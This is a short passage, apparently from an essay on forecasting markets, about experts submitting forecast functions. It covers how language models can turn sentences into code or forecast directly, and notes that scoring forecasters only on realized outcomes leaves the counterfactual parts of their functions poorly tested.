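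The format suits quantities that follow a pattern, but much of what experts know does not fit one. A forecaster might expect ordinary growth until a particular product launches and then a sudden jump, but be unsure of the launch date. She could write a program for this, but many experts would find it easier to explain in a sentence. Language models can help translate such sentences into code. They can also produce forecasts on request, which weakens the case for collecting and storing functions at all, since a buyer could test the model's forecasts instead.

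The buyer can also use a function to answer questions that will never be settled. If the function takes the price of computer chips as an input, the buyer can use it to predict revenue if prices halved. But the forecaster is scored and paid only for accuracy at the actual price, and may have put little thought into the rest of the function. The buyer can test more of it by spreading the questions over many companies and years, but would then have to settle many more outcomes.
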